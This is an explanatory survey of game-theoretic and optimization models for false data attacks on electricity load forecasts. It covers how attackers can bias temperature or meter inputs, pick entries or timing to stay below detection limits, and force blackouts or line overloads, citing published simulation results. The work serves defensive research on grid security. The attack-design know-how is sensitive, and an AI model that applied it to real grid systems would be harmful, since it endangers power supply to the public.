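# Attacker-Defender Game Models for Attacks on Power Grid Load Forecasts

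## Load forecasts, false data and the basic terms of game theory

A load forecast is an estimate of future electricity demand. Utilities use it to decide how much power to buy, and grid operators use it to decide which generators to start, so an attacker who corrupts the data behind a forecast can cost both of them money. Attacker-defender game models treat this as a contest between two players. The attacker chooses which data to falsify, and the defender, the utility or grid operator that runs the forecasting model, chooses how to forecast and what to check. Researchers use these models to work out what each player should do, given that the other is also trying to get the best result for itself.

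The forecasts at issue are short-term ones, which Barreto and Koutsoukos (2019), in *Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks*, define as reaching from hours to weeks ahead. Past demand, temperature and the calendar go in, because people use more power on hot afternoons and less on Sundays. A series of expected loads, usually one for each hour, comes out. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, write the forecaster as a function:

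L̂(t+k) = f_θ(X(t−H), …, X(t))

X(t) contains the load, temperature and calendar data for time t, H sets how far back the input data goes, and k is the horizon, typically an hour to a day. Training chooses the model's parameters, θ, to minimize the average absolute gap between forecast and actual load over past data. Barreto and Koutsoukos built a neural network forecaster of this kind. It takes the last 24 hourly readings from 109 power meters and one thermometer in a simulated local network and predicts the total load an hour later.

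Grid operators adopted machine learning early for load forecasting, which Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, called its most successful application in grid operations. Zheng is chief technologist at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern US states and has used neural networks to forecast load for over 20 years. The operator aims for a forecast error of 1.8 percent from October to May and 2.6 percent from June to August. New York's operator, NYISO, combines neural networks with linear regressions in each of eleven zones, then adds up the zones. When six system operators from Australia, Europe and the United States met in September 2024, most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting, according to AEMO's *AI in Power Systems*. The Texas operator, ERCOT, is among them, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists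 a tool for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads as a current use.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to forecast demand, though outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. Such outputs are also a security problem, because a utility that cannot reconstruct what data went into a forecast will struggle to tell that some of it was false. Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory has tricked AI systems with manipulated data in several studies, described AI as "both a shield and a target for the grid" in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

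### One forecast, from weather feed to purchase

*Create Demand Forecast* (2023), ISO New England's own procedure, sets out the steps for preparing a forecast during the morning. The employee on duty collects weather forecasts from three services for 23 places across the region. Three more firms supply solar forecasts, because customers' own panels reduce demand on the grid. Where the weather services disagree, the employee compares their forecasts with those from the National Weather Service and other public sources, and checks how accurate each has been over the past seven days. The best available forecast then goes into the models.

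Several models run side by side. Some of the neural networks give more weight to the last two days of load and weather, while others weight the recent past evenly. A separate program searches the archive for up to five past days that resemble the coming one, and staff adjust the loads of those days for differences in weather and for growth in demand. The employee assigns each model a weight, which is lower if its results have diverged from the others, and can alter the blended forecast by hand. A colleague reviews it. Staff issue the first forecast, covering the current day and the next six, by 05:30 and the second by 09:30. If actual demand later differs from the forecast by more than 400 megawatts and seems likely to keep doing so, they issue a new one.

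Utilities and other retailers also make their own forecasts. They buy power at wholesale prices that vary and sell it to most customers at a flat rate, so they bear the risk of forecasting wrong. They buy much of this power on the day-ahead market, where the regional operator schedules production to meet the next day's forecast demand, according to *RTO in America* from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. ISO New England's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) says that the day-ahead market trades in one-hour intervals and the real-time market, which runs during the day itself, in five-minute intervals. The real-time market also settles differences left over from the day-ahead market. In an example from ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set*, a buyer purchases 100 megawatts a day ahead at $52 each, turns out to need 150, and pays the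 real-time price of $55 each for the other 50.

The operator uses its own load forecast to check the market's day-ahead schedule. ISO New England's *Perform Reserve Adequacy Analysis* (2024) describes a routine, finished by 17:00, in which staff take the approved schedule and replace the demand that buyers committed to with the operator's forecast. They start extra generators if the schedule cannot cover the forecast load plus reserves, the spare capacity kept for surprises. Since 2025, the forecast has also had a more direct role through ISO New England's Forecast Energy Requirement, which covers the gap when the day-ahead market secures less physical energy than the operating forecast calls for. The cost falls within that market.

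Unit commitment is the choice of which generators to switch on. Economic dispatch then divides the actual load among the running generators as cheaply as possible. In Chen and colleagues' model, the operator uses the forecast only for unit commitment. The schedule is already fixed when the true load appears in economic dispatch, so if the running generators cannot meet that load, the operator has to cut off some customers.

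False data can enter this chain at several points. False data injection means replacing true measurements or forecasts with altered ones before the defender uses them. The attacker in Barreto and Koutsoukos adds a bias to the load readings of some meters. Chen and colleagues chose to alter the temperature forecast, reasoning that operators guard the trained model but have to get weather data from outside. Both are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a forecaster that is already trained. A poisoning attack alters the archive of data on which the forecaster trains. One false meter reading can serve both kinds of attack, first as an input to today's forecast and later, once it has entered the archive, as a training example. An attacker may also leave the inputs alone and alter the finished forecast before it reaches the people who use it to schedule or buy power.

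New England's routine would probably catch a crude falsification, such as a feed that put Boston 20 degrees warmer than two other services did. The attackers in the literature therefore work under a limit, such as a few degrees of temperature or a certain number of electricity meters. But neither of these two 2019 papers simulated competing weather services or a human reviewer, so their results describe a forecaster with fewer checks than New England's.

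### Noise that responds

A forecaster trained in the ordinary way can cope with some bad data, such as sensor failures and inaccurate weather forecasts, because training on a long record teaches the model roughly how far to rely on each input. This works as long as future errors resemble past ones. An attacker breaks that condition by studying the forecaster and then choosing the errors. Chen and colleagues note that the attack resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the model's inputs instead of its parameters, and does so to increase the error rather than reduce it.

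In a simple example, a defender has two sensors, A and B, and must base today's forecast on one of them. Both are equally good when uncorrupted. The attacker can corrupt one. If the attacker corrupts the sensor in use, the defender loses 10 if that sensor is A and 5 if it is B (in thousands of dollars, say). If the attacker corrupts the idle sensor, the defender loses nothing.

| Defender's loss | Attacker corrupts A | Attacker corrupts B |
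|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | 10 | 0 |
| Defender uses B | 0 | 5 |

Suppose random faults, rather than an attacker, corrupt A on one day in five and B on the other four. The average daily loss is 10 × 1/5 = 2 if the defender uses A and 5 × 4/5 = 4 if the defender uses B, so the defender should use A every day. If an attacker learns of this policy, the attacker corrupts A every day and the daily loss rises to 10. If the defender studies the new record and switches to B, the attacker does too, and the loss is 5. More data would not help the defender, because the pattern of errors changes whenever the policy does.

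### Strategies and equilibria

Game theory describes such situations by each player's payoff, the number that player tries to maximize. A loss is a negative payoff, so the defender's payoffs here are the table entries with a minus sign. If the attacker's payoffs are the entries themselves, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A pure strategy picks one action for certain. Against an attacker who knows which one, the defender's best pure strategy is to use B and lose 5. A mixed strategy picks among the actions at random, with fixed probabilities. Let the defender use A with probability p. An attacker who corrupts A then inflicts an expected loss of 10p, and one who corrupts B inflicts 5(1 − p). Raising p makes the first larger and the second smaller, so the worse of the two is at its lowest where they are equal:

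10p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

The expected loss is then 10/3, about 3.33, whichever sensor the attacker corrupts. A defender who instead tosses a fair coin loses 5 on average to an attacker who always corrupts A, which is no better than using B every day. The defender must also keep the draw secret until the attacker has acted. An attacker who could see it would inflict a loss of 10 a third of the time and 5 the rest, or 6.67 on average, which is worse for the defender than using B every day.

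A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in this game, because the defender would gain by switching sensors if the attacker hits the one in use, and the attacker would gain by switching if it misses. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, and in it the attacker also picks A with probability 1/3. The defender's expected loss is then 10/3 with either sensor (10 × 1/3 with A, 5 × 2/3 with B). The attacker targets B more often, even though hitting it does less damage, because the defender uses B more often.

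In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. This fits forecasting fairly well. A utility has to build a forecaster before using it, and an attacker can then study it by sending it queries or by training a copy on similar data. Chen and colleagues tested both methods. Barreto and Koutsoukos accordingly let their defender move first, in a game with many sensors instead of two and directly opposed payoffs. In such a game, the attacker observes the defender's probabilities but not the day's draw. In the two-sensor game, the defender who commits first again does best with p = 1/3 and again loses 10/3. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a player in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy.

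Outside zero-sum games, the order of moves can matter a good deal. Suppose the attacker earns 1 for a hit on either sensor, while the defender still loses 10 or 5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender now uses each sensor half the time, and its expected loss is still 10/3. If the defender instead commits first to using A slightly less than half the time, the attacker sees that the defender uses B more often and corrupts B every day. The defender's expected loss then falls to about 2.5. Modelling the game as zero-sum therefore means assuming that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. That assumption may not fit both a generating company seeking profit and a saboteur seeking a blackout.

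### A small literature

The literature on games over load forecasts is small. Its core is two games from 2019, including one by Barreto and Koutsoukos. In the same year, Chen and colleagues presented what they believed was the first study of the security of load forecasting in power system operations. It covers attacks but does not include a defender who adapts. More recent work has also focused on attacks. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), for instance, formulates the attacker's problem and traces how false forecasts can disturb the restoration of a local network.

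Earlier research on false data in power grids concentrated on state estimation, in which an operator infers the grid's present condition from its meter readings. Much of the game theory relevant to load forecasts comes from that research or from work on industrial control. It does not automatically apply to forecasts, because operators can use the physics of the network to check meter readings against one another in state estimation, but have no equally strict equations for tomorrow's demand.

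## What the attacker can change, and how far

In the two-sensor game, the attacker could corrupt one sensor but not both. If the attacker could corrupt both, randomizing would not help, because the defender would do best to use B every day and would lose 5 instead of 3.33. The modeler therefore has to fix the attacker's options before solving the game. For a load forecaster, this means deciding which inputs the attacker can reach, how much they know about the model, and whether they want the forecast too high or too low. It also means setting an attack budget, which limits how many inputs the attacker may change and by how much.

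### Inputs within reach

Load readings are the most direct target. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied entries in a public load record by random numbers and compared four kinds of forecasting model. Support vector regression, a fitting method that is fairly insensitive to outliers, was the most robust, followed closely by ordinary linear regression, but all four models failed once the corruption was large. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) defines the attack budget by k, the percentage of load values changed, and p, the percentage by which each is changed. Upward changes make the utility overestimate demand and lose money, while downward changes are meant to cause blackouts. Both papers study poisoning attacks that alter randomly chosen entries. An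 attacker who chooses entries by studying the model can do at least as much damage on the same budget.

Attackers can also alter weather data. Chen and colleagues let their attacker change only temperatures, but *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) treats six weather inputs as open to attack, including humidity and wind speed. It treats the month, date and time as safe because the operator can easily check them. Where households submit forecasts of their own consumption, an attacker can shift or mirror those instead.

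### The attack as an optimization problem

Chen and colleagues write the attacker's problem in terms of the forecaster f_θ. The attacker chooses altered temperatures, marked with a tilde, to

minimize γ · f_θ(X̃(t−H), …, X̃(t))

subject to ‖X̃temp(t−i) − Xtemp(t−i)‖_p ≤ ε for i = 0, …, H.

The attacker pushes the forecast down when γ = 1 and up when γ = −1. The attacker does not need to know the actual load, because it does not appear in the formula. If the original forecast was accurate, moving it a long way makes it wrong.

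The second line is the budget. Each hour's temperature data is a list of numbers, such as one for each city, and the p-norm measures how far the altered list is from the true one. With p = 0, it counts the altered entries. With p = 1, it adds up the sizes of the changes, so limiting it also limits the average change. With p = ∞, it is the largest single change. Chen and colleagues relate these choices of p to different checks a defender might run.

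A small linear forecaster shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the forecast, in megawatts, depends on the temperatures in three cities:

L̂ = b + 60T₁ + 30T₂ + 10T₃

If the attacker changes the temperatures by δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the forecast moves by 60δ₁ + 30δ₂ + 10δ₃.

| Budget | Attacker's best choice | Largest shift | Shift at ε = 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change at most ε (p = ∞) | Change all three by ε | 100ε | 300 MW |
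| Total change at most ε (p = 1) | Change city 1 by ε | 60ε | 180 MW |
| One altered entry (p = 0) | Change city 1 by any amount | No limit | No limit |
| One altered entry, changed by at most ε | Change city 1 by ε | 60ε | 180 MW |

The largest shift is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values when p = ∞, and ε times the largest absolute value when p = 1. If the forecast error without an attack is e, an attacker who can push in either direction can raise the absolute error to |e| plus that shift, so the maximum error grows linearly with ε. Limiting the number of changed entries does not bound the error unless the size of the changes is also limited.

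Ordinary noise of the same size does less harm than an attack because its errors partly cancel. If n inputs have the same coefficient w and each is off by ε in a random direction, the typical error in the forecast is √n · wε. An attacker who pushes all the inputs in the same direction causes an error of n · wε, which is ten times as large when there are 100 inputs.

An accurate model can also have large coefficients that normally offset each other. Suppose a model's temperature coefficients are 50 megawatts per degree for one city and −40 for its neighbour. The two cities usually warm up together, so one degree of warming raises the forecast by only 10 megawatts, and the large coefficients cause little error on past data. An attacker who raises the first city's temperature input by a degree and lowers the second's by a degree raises the forecast by 90 megawatts.

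When the forecasting model is a neural network, which is nonlinear, Chen and colleagues' problem has no formula for its solution. Their attacks search for damaging temperatures but may not find the worst ones, so the same budget could allow larger errors than they measured. Xu and Teng found the exact worst case for a small network by rewriting the search as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimization problem that standard solvers can handle. Larger networks take much more computation.

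### What a few degrees did to Swiss forecasts

Chen and colleagues tested their attacks on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017, mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. The weather inputs included day-ahead forecasts for cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne. They trained three neural networks on 80 percent of the data and used the rest for validation and testing. The feed-forward network took in all the past hours at once, while the recurrent network and the LSTM processed them in order.

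The study considers attackers with three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the forecaster's parameters. The two black-box attackers know only what type of model it is, but one has past data on which to train a copy, and the other can send the real forecaster a limited number of queries. The table gives the average percentage error when the black-box attackers could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C).

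| Forecaster | No attack | Attacker with a trained copy | Attacker with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

When the attacker could change temperatures by at most 1°F, the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. With a 5°F limit, some errors exceeded 1,200 megawatts, or at least an eighth of the load. The query attack did about as much damage to this network as the white-box attack, so keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. Attacks that lowered the forecast generally caused larger percentage errors than attacks that raised it.

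These networks were small, with three or four layers, and the black-box conditions favored the attacker. The copy was trained on exactly the same data as the forecaster it imitated, and Chen and colleagues say that less or different data could weaken the attack. An attacker could plausibly query a forecaster that a company sells as an online service, but much less plausibly one run by an operator like ISO New England, which routinely produces two scheduled forecasts a day. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) makes a similar point about weather models, where 1,000 queries would take about 500 days at one run every twelve hours. The trained copy is the more realistic threat to such operators, since Chen and colleagues got their own load data from a public European platform.

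An attacker can benefit from knowing the grid as well as the forecaster. In a follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and colleagues added a second budget, the number of local load forecasts the attacker can corrupt. In their simulated network, an attacker who knew the layout could force the operator to cut off customers by corrupting fewer of these forecasts than an attacker who didn't.

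### Which entries, and when

When a budget limits how many entries an attacker can change, the choice of entries matters. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* limits both the number of weather entries its attack can alter and the size of each change. Using 72 hours of past data, it compares this attack with a standard one under the same limit on size. With ten well-chosen entries, its attack increased the squared forecast error 2.41 times as much as the standard attack did for an LSTM, and 3.43 times as much for a network that combined an LSTM with another design. Going from ten entries to 100 increased the error further, but by less and less.

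An attacker free to alter every entry can do at least as much damage as one limited to ten, because it could always copy the ten-entry attack. The standard attack must therefore have altered less useful entries or used a poor search method. The forecaster's weakness lay in a few inputs, which a defender can protect more easily than all of them.

In Xu and Teng's model, the attacker blocks inputs instead of altering them. They argue that this takes much less effort, because the attacker does not have to forge a plausible reading and send it on. The attacker's budget is the number of inputs it can block, up to six. Raising the budget above three made little difference, and the worst case usually involved blocking three inputs even when six were allowed. Replacing a missing value with zero led to larger errors than replacing it with the historical average, so the operator can reduce the damage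 through its choice of replacement value. Some forecasts could not be lowered, because every combination of blocked inputs raised them.

Timing also matters, according to *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on minute-by-minute forecasts of household electricity use. The attacker altered data at fewer than 10 percent of time steps. At those steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that altered a similar share without regard to timing. But this comparison may overstate the benefit of timing. The attacker chose steps at which the forecaster's range of likely values was unusually wide, which normally means that demand is hard to predict, and the reported error includes any error the forecaster would have made there without an attack.

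### When a larger error does less damage

An attacker can change the shape of a forecast over the day as well as make it too high or too low. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied this with forecasts of electricity prices in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* In industrial demand response, a factory moves production to the hours when it expects power to be cheap. The study's forecaster predicts the next day's 24 hourly prices in Germany from five inputs: a load forecast, forecasts of solar, onshore wind and offshore wind power, and the previous day's prices.

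They compared two white-box attacks. The untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The mirror attack pushes it towards a target in which expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive:

target price = daily mean − 3 × (forecast price − daily mean)

In tests on data from November 2024, the untargeted attack moved the price forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factories more because it changed which hours looked cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to move all the day's prices up or down together. A factory that has to make a fixed amount each day then expects a different bill, but the cheapest hours and its best schedule stay the same.

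Kortmann and Cramer call the limit on each change the attack rate and measure it roughly in standard deviations of the input. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use the same term for the share of time steps attacked. Kortmann and Cramer took 0.1 as the highest rate at which an attack could go unnoticed. At that rate, all four electrolysis plants they simulated kept more than 90 percent of their savings from flexible production, even under the mirror attack.

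| Plant | Saved in the month, no attack | Lost to mirror attack at 0.1 | Lost to mirror attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. The season also mattered. In the summer months of 2024, a generic flexible plant still benefited from responding to prices at 0.5, because solar power gave daily prices a pattern that the attack could not easily reverse.

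These results concern price forecasts and factories, so the euro amounts do not carry over to a utility's load forecast. But a game model of attacks on load forecasts can still misidentify the most dangerous attack if it uses forecast error as the attacker's payoff.

### Where the limit comes from

Kortmann and Cramer's reassuring conclusion depends on the 0.1 limit, which they set by eye. They plotted the altered inputs for one day, November 29, 2024, and judged that a person could fairly easily spot changes above 0.1. They did not run a detector or test whether people would notice. Other studies of forecasting attacks set their limits quite differently.

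| Study | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 5°F | Altered temperature curves still look similar |
| Xu and Teng | 0.2 of an input's range | Larger changes called unrealistic |
| Kortmann and Cramer | About 0.1 standard deviations | Plots of one day's inputs |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.15 of an input's range | Three sizes tried, each scored with a detector |
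| Imgrund and colleagues | Noise equal to 0.25% of the normal error's standard deviation | Estimated influence of one satellite, then a statistical test |

The limits differ widely. In a city where temperatures range from −10 to 35°C, Xu and Teng's limit would allow a change of 9°C, about four times the 2.2°C that Chen and colleagues use for their main results.

Imgrund and colleagues came closest to basing the attacker's budget on real-world limits. They attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model, and limited the noise the attacker could add to what a single compromised satellite might contribute. About 100 satellites supply the input data, so they assumed a share somewhat below the average. They then gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, exact knowledge of the normal noise level, and applied a standard test for excess variance. The test detected about 3 percent of the attacks that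 faked extreme temperatures or winds and 0.2 percent of those that faked extreme rain, but most of the attacks made with two older methods. The test measures only the total amount of noise, so a detector that checks for suspicious patterns might do better.

At the full budget, the attack could raise the temperature forecast two days ahead for a chosen place by 24.6°C. A budget of a few degrees at the load forecaster's input may therefore be too small to represent an attacker who corrupts the weather observations. A 24.6°C error would stand out, but the attacker could aim for a smaller one. Comparing weather services would be less likely to reveal the error if several of them relied on the same corrupted observations.

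Whether the defender notices a change depends on its size and on what the defender can compare the altered data with. The load, wind and solar forecasts in Kortmann and Cramer's study are available on a public platform. If an attacker altered them on the way to a factory, the factory could detect even a tiny change by downloading a second copy. This check would fail if the attacker altered the forecasts before publication, because both copies would contain the same change.

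The budget directly affects the payoffs. If a larger ε doubles both losses in the two-sensor game, to 20 and 10, the defender should still use A with probability 1/3, but the expected daily loss rises from 3.33 to 6.67. A check that costs 4 a day and stops the attack altogether would then be worth buying only at the larger budget.

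## What a wrong forecast costs and who gains

To turn a forecast error into payoffs, a modeler has to decide what it costs the defender and what it earns the attacker. Barreto and Koutsoukos take both amounts from the electricity market. Their utility buys exactly the forecast demand a day ahead and trades the difference in real time. If ŷ is the forecast, y the actual demand, and p_DA and p_RT the day-ahead and real-time prices, the utility's bill for an hour is

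ŷ · p_DA + (y − ŷ) · p_RT

When the forecast is too high, the second term is negative, because the utility sells the surplus back.

Suppose an attack lowers the forecast by δ (a negative δ raises it). The utility then buys δ less a day ahead and δ more in real time, so its bill changes by

−δ · (p_DA − p_RT)

With a day-ahead price of $40 per megawatt-hour, an error of 100 megawatt-hours can cost the utility money or save it money:

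| Change in the utility's bill | Real-time price $60 | Real-time price $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack lowers forecast by 100 MWh | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Attack raises forecast by 100 MWh | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

The attacker in this model is a generating company. Barreto and Koutsoukos assume that the cost of generation depends only on how much power customers actually use, which the attack does not change. Generators as a group therefore gain exactly what the utility loses.

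Over many hours, the attacker's average gain is −E[δ(p_DA − p_RT)], where E is the expected value. In their Lemma 1, Barreto and Koutsoukos assume that δ and the price gap are independent, so the expression splits into −E[δ] · E[p_DA − p_RT]. The attacker then profits by lowering the forecast on average if real-time power is more expensive on average, and by raising it if day-ahead power is. If either average is zero, so is the expected profit. They also assume that the attack doesn't change the distribution of prices. For the rest of their paper, they assume that real-time power is on average at least as expensive as day-ahead power, so their attacker wants forecasts that are too low.

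### Prices that move

A large utility's purchases affect prices, so an attack that lowers its forecast can reduce its bill. Suppose the utility needs 1,000 megawatt-hours and would have bought them all a day ahead at $40 each, for $40,000. An attack lowers its forecast to 900, and it buys the other 100 later at $60 each. If the day-ahead price stays at $40, the bill rises to $42,000. But if the drop in day-ahead demand lowers that price to $37, the utility pays $33,300 for the first 900 and $6,000 for the rest, or $39,300 in total, which is $700 less than it would have paid without the attack.

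A buyer can exploit this effect deliberately. In the model from *Virtual Trading in Multi-Settlement Electricity Markets* (2025), a single large buyer facing a conventional supplier does best by bidding for too little power a day ahead. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) looks for signs of such bidding in three European countries by counting how often day-ahead sales fell 10 percent below actual consumption, and attributes the gap to participants who under-report their demand whenever that pays. The utility in Barreto and Koutsoukos's model always bids its forecast, so it never deliberately under-reports its demand.

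Speculators called virtual traders limit such price gaps by buying power in one market and selling it in the other, without producing or using any. *Virtual Trading in Multi-Settlement Electricity Markets* proves that the day-ahead price equals the expected real-time price when the number of virtual traders is unlimited. By Lemma 1, the expected profit is then zero, however far the attacker lowers the forecast.

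An attacker could still profit by timing changes to the forecast around the price gap, which the independence assumption rules out. Suppose the day-ahead price is always $40 and the real-time price is $60 in half the hours and $20 in the others, so the average gap is zero. An attacker who lowers the forecast by 100 megawatt-hours in the expensive hours and raises it by 100 in the cheap ones adds $2,000 to the bill every hour, even though the average δ is also zero.

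Such timing is plausible, since traders already try to predict when large price gaps will occur. *Trading Electrons* (2026), which studies these predictions, notes that errors in demand forecasts can cause a gap between the two prices. Barreto and Koutsoukos's attacker cannot react to the current state of the grid but can repeat the same biases every 24 hours. Prices also tend to follow a daily pattern, so δ and the price gap could be correlated even in this attack.

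The attacker also receives only part of the proceeds. A generator is paid the day-ahead price for its scheduled output and the real-time price only for what it produces beyond that (*PowerMarketJax*, 2026). If the attacker's plants supply a fifth of the missing 100 megawatt-hours in the $60 example, the attacker earns an extra $400, and competitors who took no part in the attack earn the other $1,600.

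*Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service and Time-Delay Attacks* (Krohl, Basnet and Zografopoulos, 2026) roughly estimates the cost of attacks that block meter readings, which can lead a utility to underestimate demand. In a simulated network with eight meters, dropping half the data packets on some links caused 5.31 percent of requests for readings to fail. At New England's real-time prices, the same failure rate across 10,000 meters would cost $1,009 a day in normal conditions and up to $5,097 a day when prices are high.

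These figures are probably too high. Krohl and colleagues price the missing energy at the full real-time price, but a utility that buys less energy a day ahead also avoids paying the day-ahead price for it. If the day-ahead price were $40 and the real-time price $60, the extra cost would be only a third of their estimate. A utility could also fill in missing readings from past data, so its forecast might not fall by the full amount.

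### When generators cannot meet the load

In the market model, the utility can always buy the missing power in real time. In their follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when too few generators are ready to supply it. They used two standard test networks, the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus systems, where a bus is a point at which lines, generators or customers connect. The operator scheduled generators a day ahead from forecasts based on Swiss data, with a reserve of 3 percent of forecast demand, and then had to meet the actual load with only those generators.

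Both networks had more than 1.5 times the capacity needed for the year's peak, and the operator never had to cut off customers when the temperature data was correct. The attacks caused shortages by leaving generators switched off. In some cases the load exceeded the capacity of the running generators. In others the load rose faster than those generators could increase their output, or serving it would have overloaded a line.

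On the 14-bus network, an attacker who knew the layout and could change temperature data by up to 5°F forced the operator to cut off customers on more than 100 of 122 test days. Corrupting a single local forecast was enough on more than 40 days. In a one-day example on the 118-bus network, corrupting a few local forecasts led the operator to leave several generators off, which overloaded lines and left some customers without power.

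The counts depend heavily on the assumption that the operator cannot revise the schedule. In Chen and colleagues' earlier tests, changes of up to 4°F raised the average error of the same type of network to about 12 percent, four times the reserve in this simulation. Unlike the simulated operator, New England's operator would have chances to correct such an error, because it issues new forecasts during the day and can start extra generators.

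Operators have less room to correct forecast errors after a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* simulates a local network of 123 buses, split into four microgrids that restart on their own power sources. A planner uses forecasts to decide which customers to reconnect at each stage, and a second calculation tests the plan against the actual loads. The plan failed this test in three of the four microgrids. The loads in the table come from a run in which the attacker altered eight weather entries.

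| Microgrid | Stage that failed | Planned load | Actual load | Fewest altered entries that caused failure | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 4 | 81% |

In microgrid 4, the planned load was only 0.8 percent too low. Most power sources keep to their planned output, so one source in each microgrid has to make up any difference between planned and actual load. In stage 1, that source can raise its output freely up to its maximum. From stage 2 on, its output is also subject to a limit on sudden changes, which keeps the frequency stable. Microgrid 4 absorbed an error of 21 kilowatts in stage 1 but failed when the error was 22 kilowatts in stage 2.

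An ordinary forecast could easily be wrong by 0.8 percent. New England's strictest error target for its region-wide forecast is 1.8 percent. The simulation assumes the forecast is accurate when there is no attack, but a plan with so little margin would often fail even without an attacker. The practical lesson is mainly to keep spare capacity. The paper recommends drawing more power from the other sources in the early stages, so that the balancing source has room to respond later.

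### An attacker who anticipates the operator

In all these cases the operator reacts to false data in a predictable way, by running its usual cost-minimizing calculation. An attacker who can run the same calculation can search for the false data that leads to the most useful response. Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another:

maximize F(a, x*(a)) over the allowed false data a,

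where x*(a) is the cheapest dispatch x given a

F is the attacker's payoff, such as profit or the overload on a line. This is a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first, whereas in Barreto and Koutsoukos's forecasting game the defender does. The operator does not know it is playing a game and responds optimally to data it believes to be true.

Most of this work concerns load redistribution attacks, which falsify where the current load is without changing the total. Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper that already used a bilevel model. If δᵢ is the false change in the load at bus i and dᵢ the true load, the attacker's main constraints are

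Σ δᵢ = 0 and −τdᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ τdᵢ

where τ is the largest fraction by which the attacker may change any load.

In a simple example, two towns, West and East, each use 100 megawatts, and the line between them can carry 100 megawatts. West has a plant that generates at $20 per megawatt-hour, and East has one that generates at $50. The operator runs only the western plant, at 200 megawatts, and sends half its output east, at a total cost of $4,000 an hour.

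Now the attacker reports loads of 80 megawatts in West and 120 in East. The operator believes that East needs more than the line can carry, so it runs the eastern plant at 20 megawatts and reduces the western plant to 180. The cost rises to $4,600, and the owner of the eastern plant sells power that the western plant could have supplied for less.

The same method can overload the line. If the true loads are 80 megawatts in West and 120 in East but the attacker reports 100 in each, the operator again runs only the western plant, at 200 megawatts. West uses 80, and the other 120 flow to East along a line built for 100. The reported total is correct in both examples.

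For larger networks, researchers usually replace the operator's calculation with a set of conditions that any cheapest dispatch must satisfy. This turns the two optimizations into a single mixed-integer program. If several dispatches are equally cheap, the model needs a rule for choosing among them. *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assumes the one that suits the attacker best. This assumption is cautious for planning a defence but may overstate the attacker's profit.

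Verma and colleagues simplified the attacker's problem further. Their attacker tries to overload lines already close to their limits, and they calculate the operator's response afterwards. On the 118-bus network, where generation cost about $135,000 an hour before the attack, false load data added $8,700 and led the operator to cut off 76 megawatts of demand. When the attacker also falsified the output of solar plants at their midday peak, the extra cost rose to $24,100 and the lost demand to 126 megawatts. These are large attacks, since a τ of 0.5 let the attacker report a load as half its true size.

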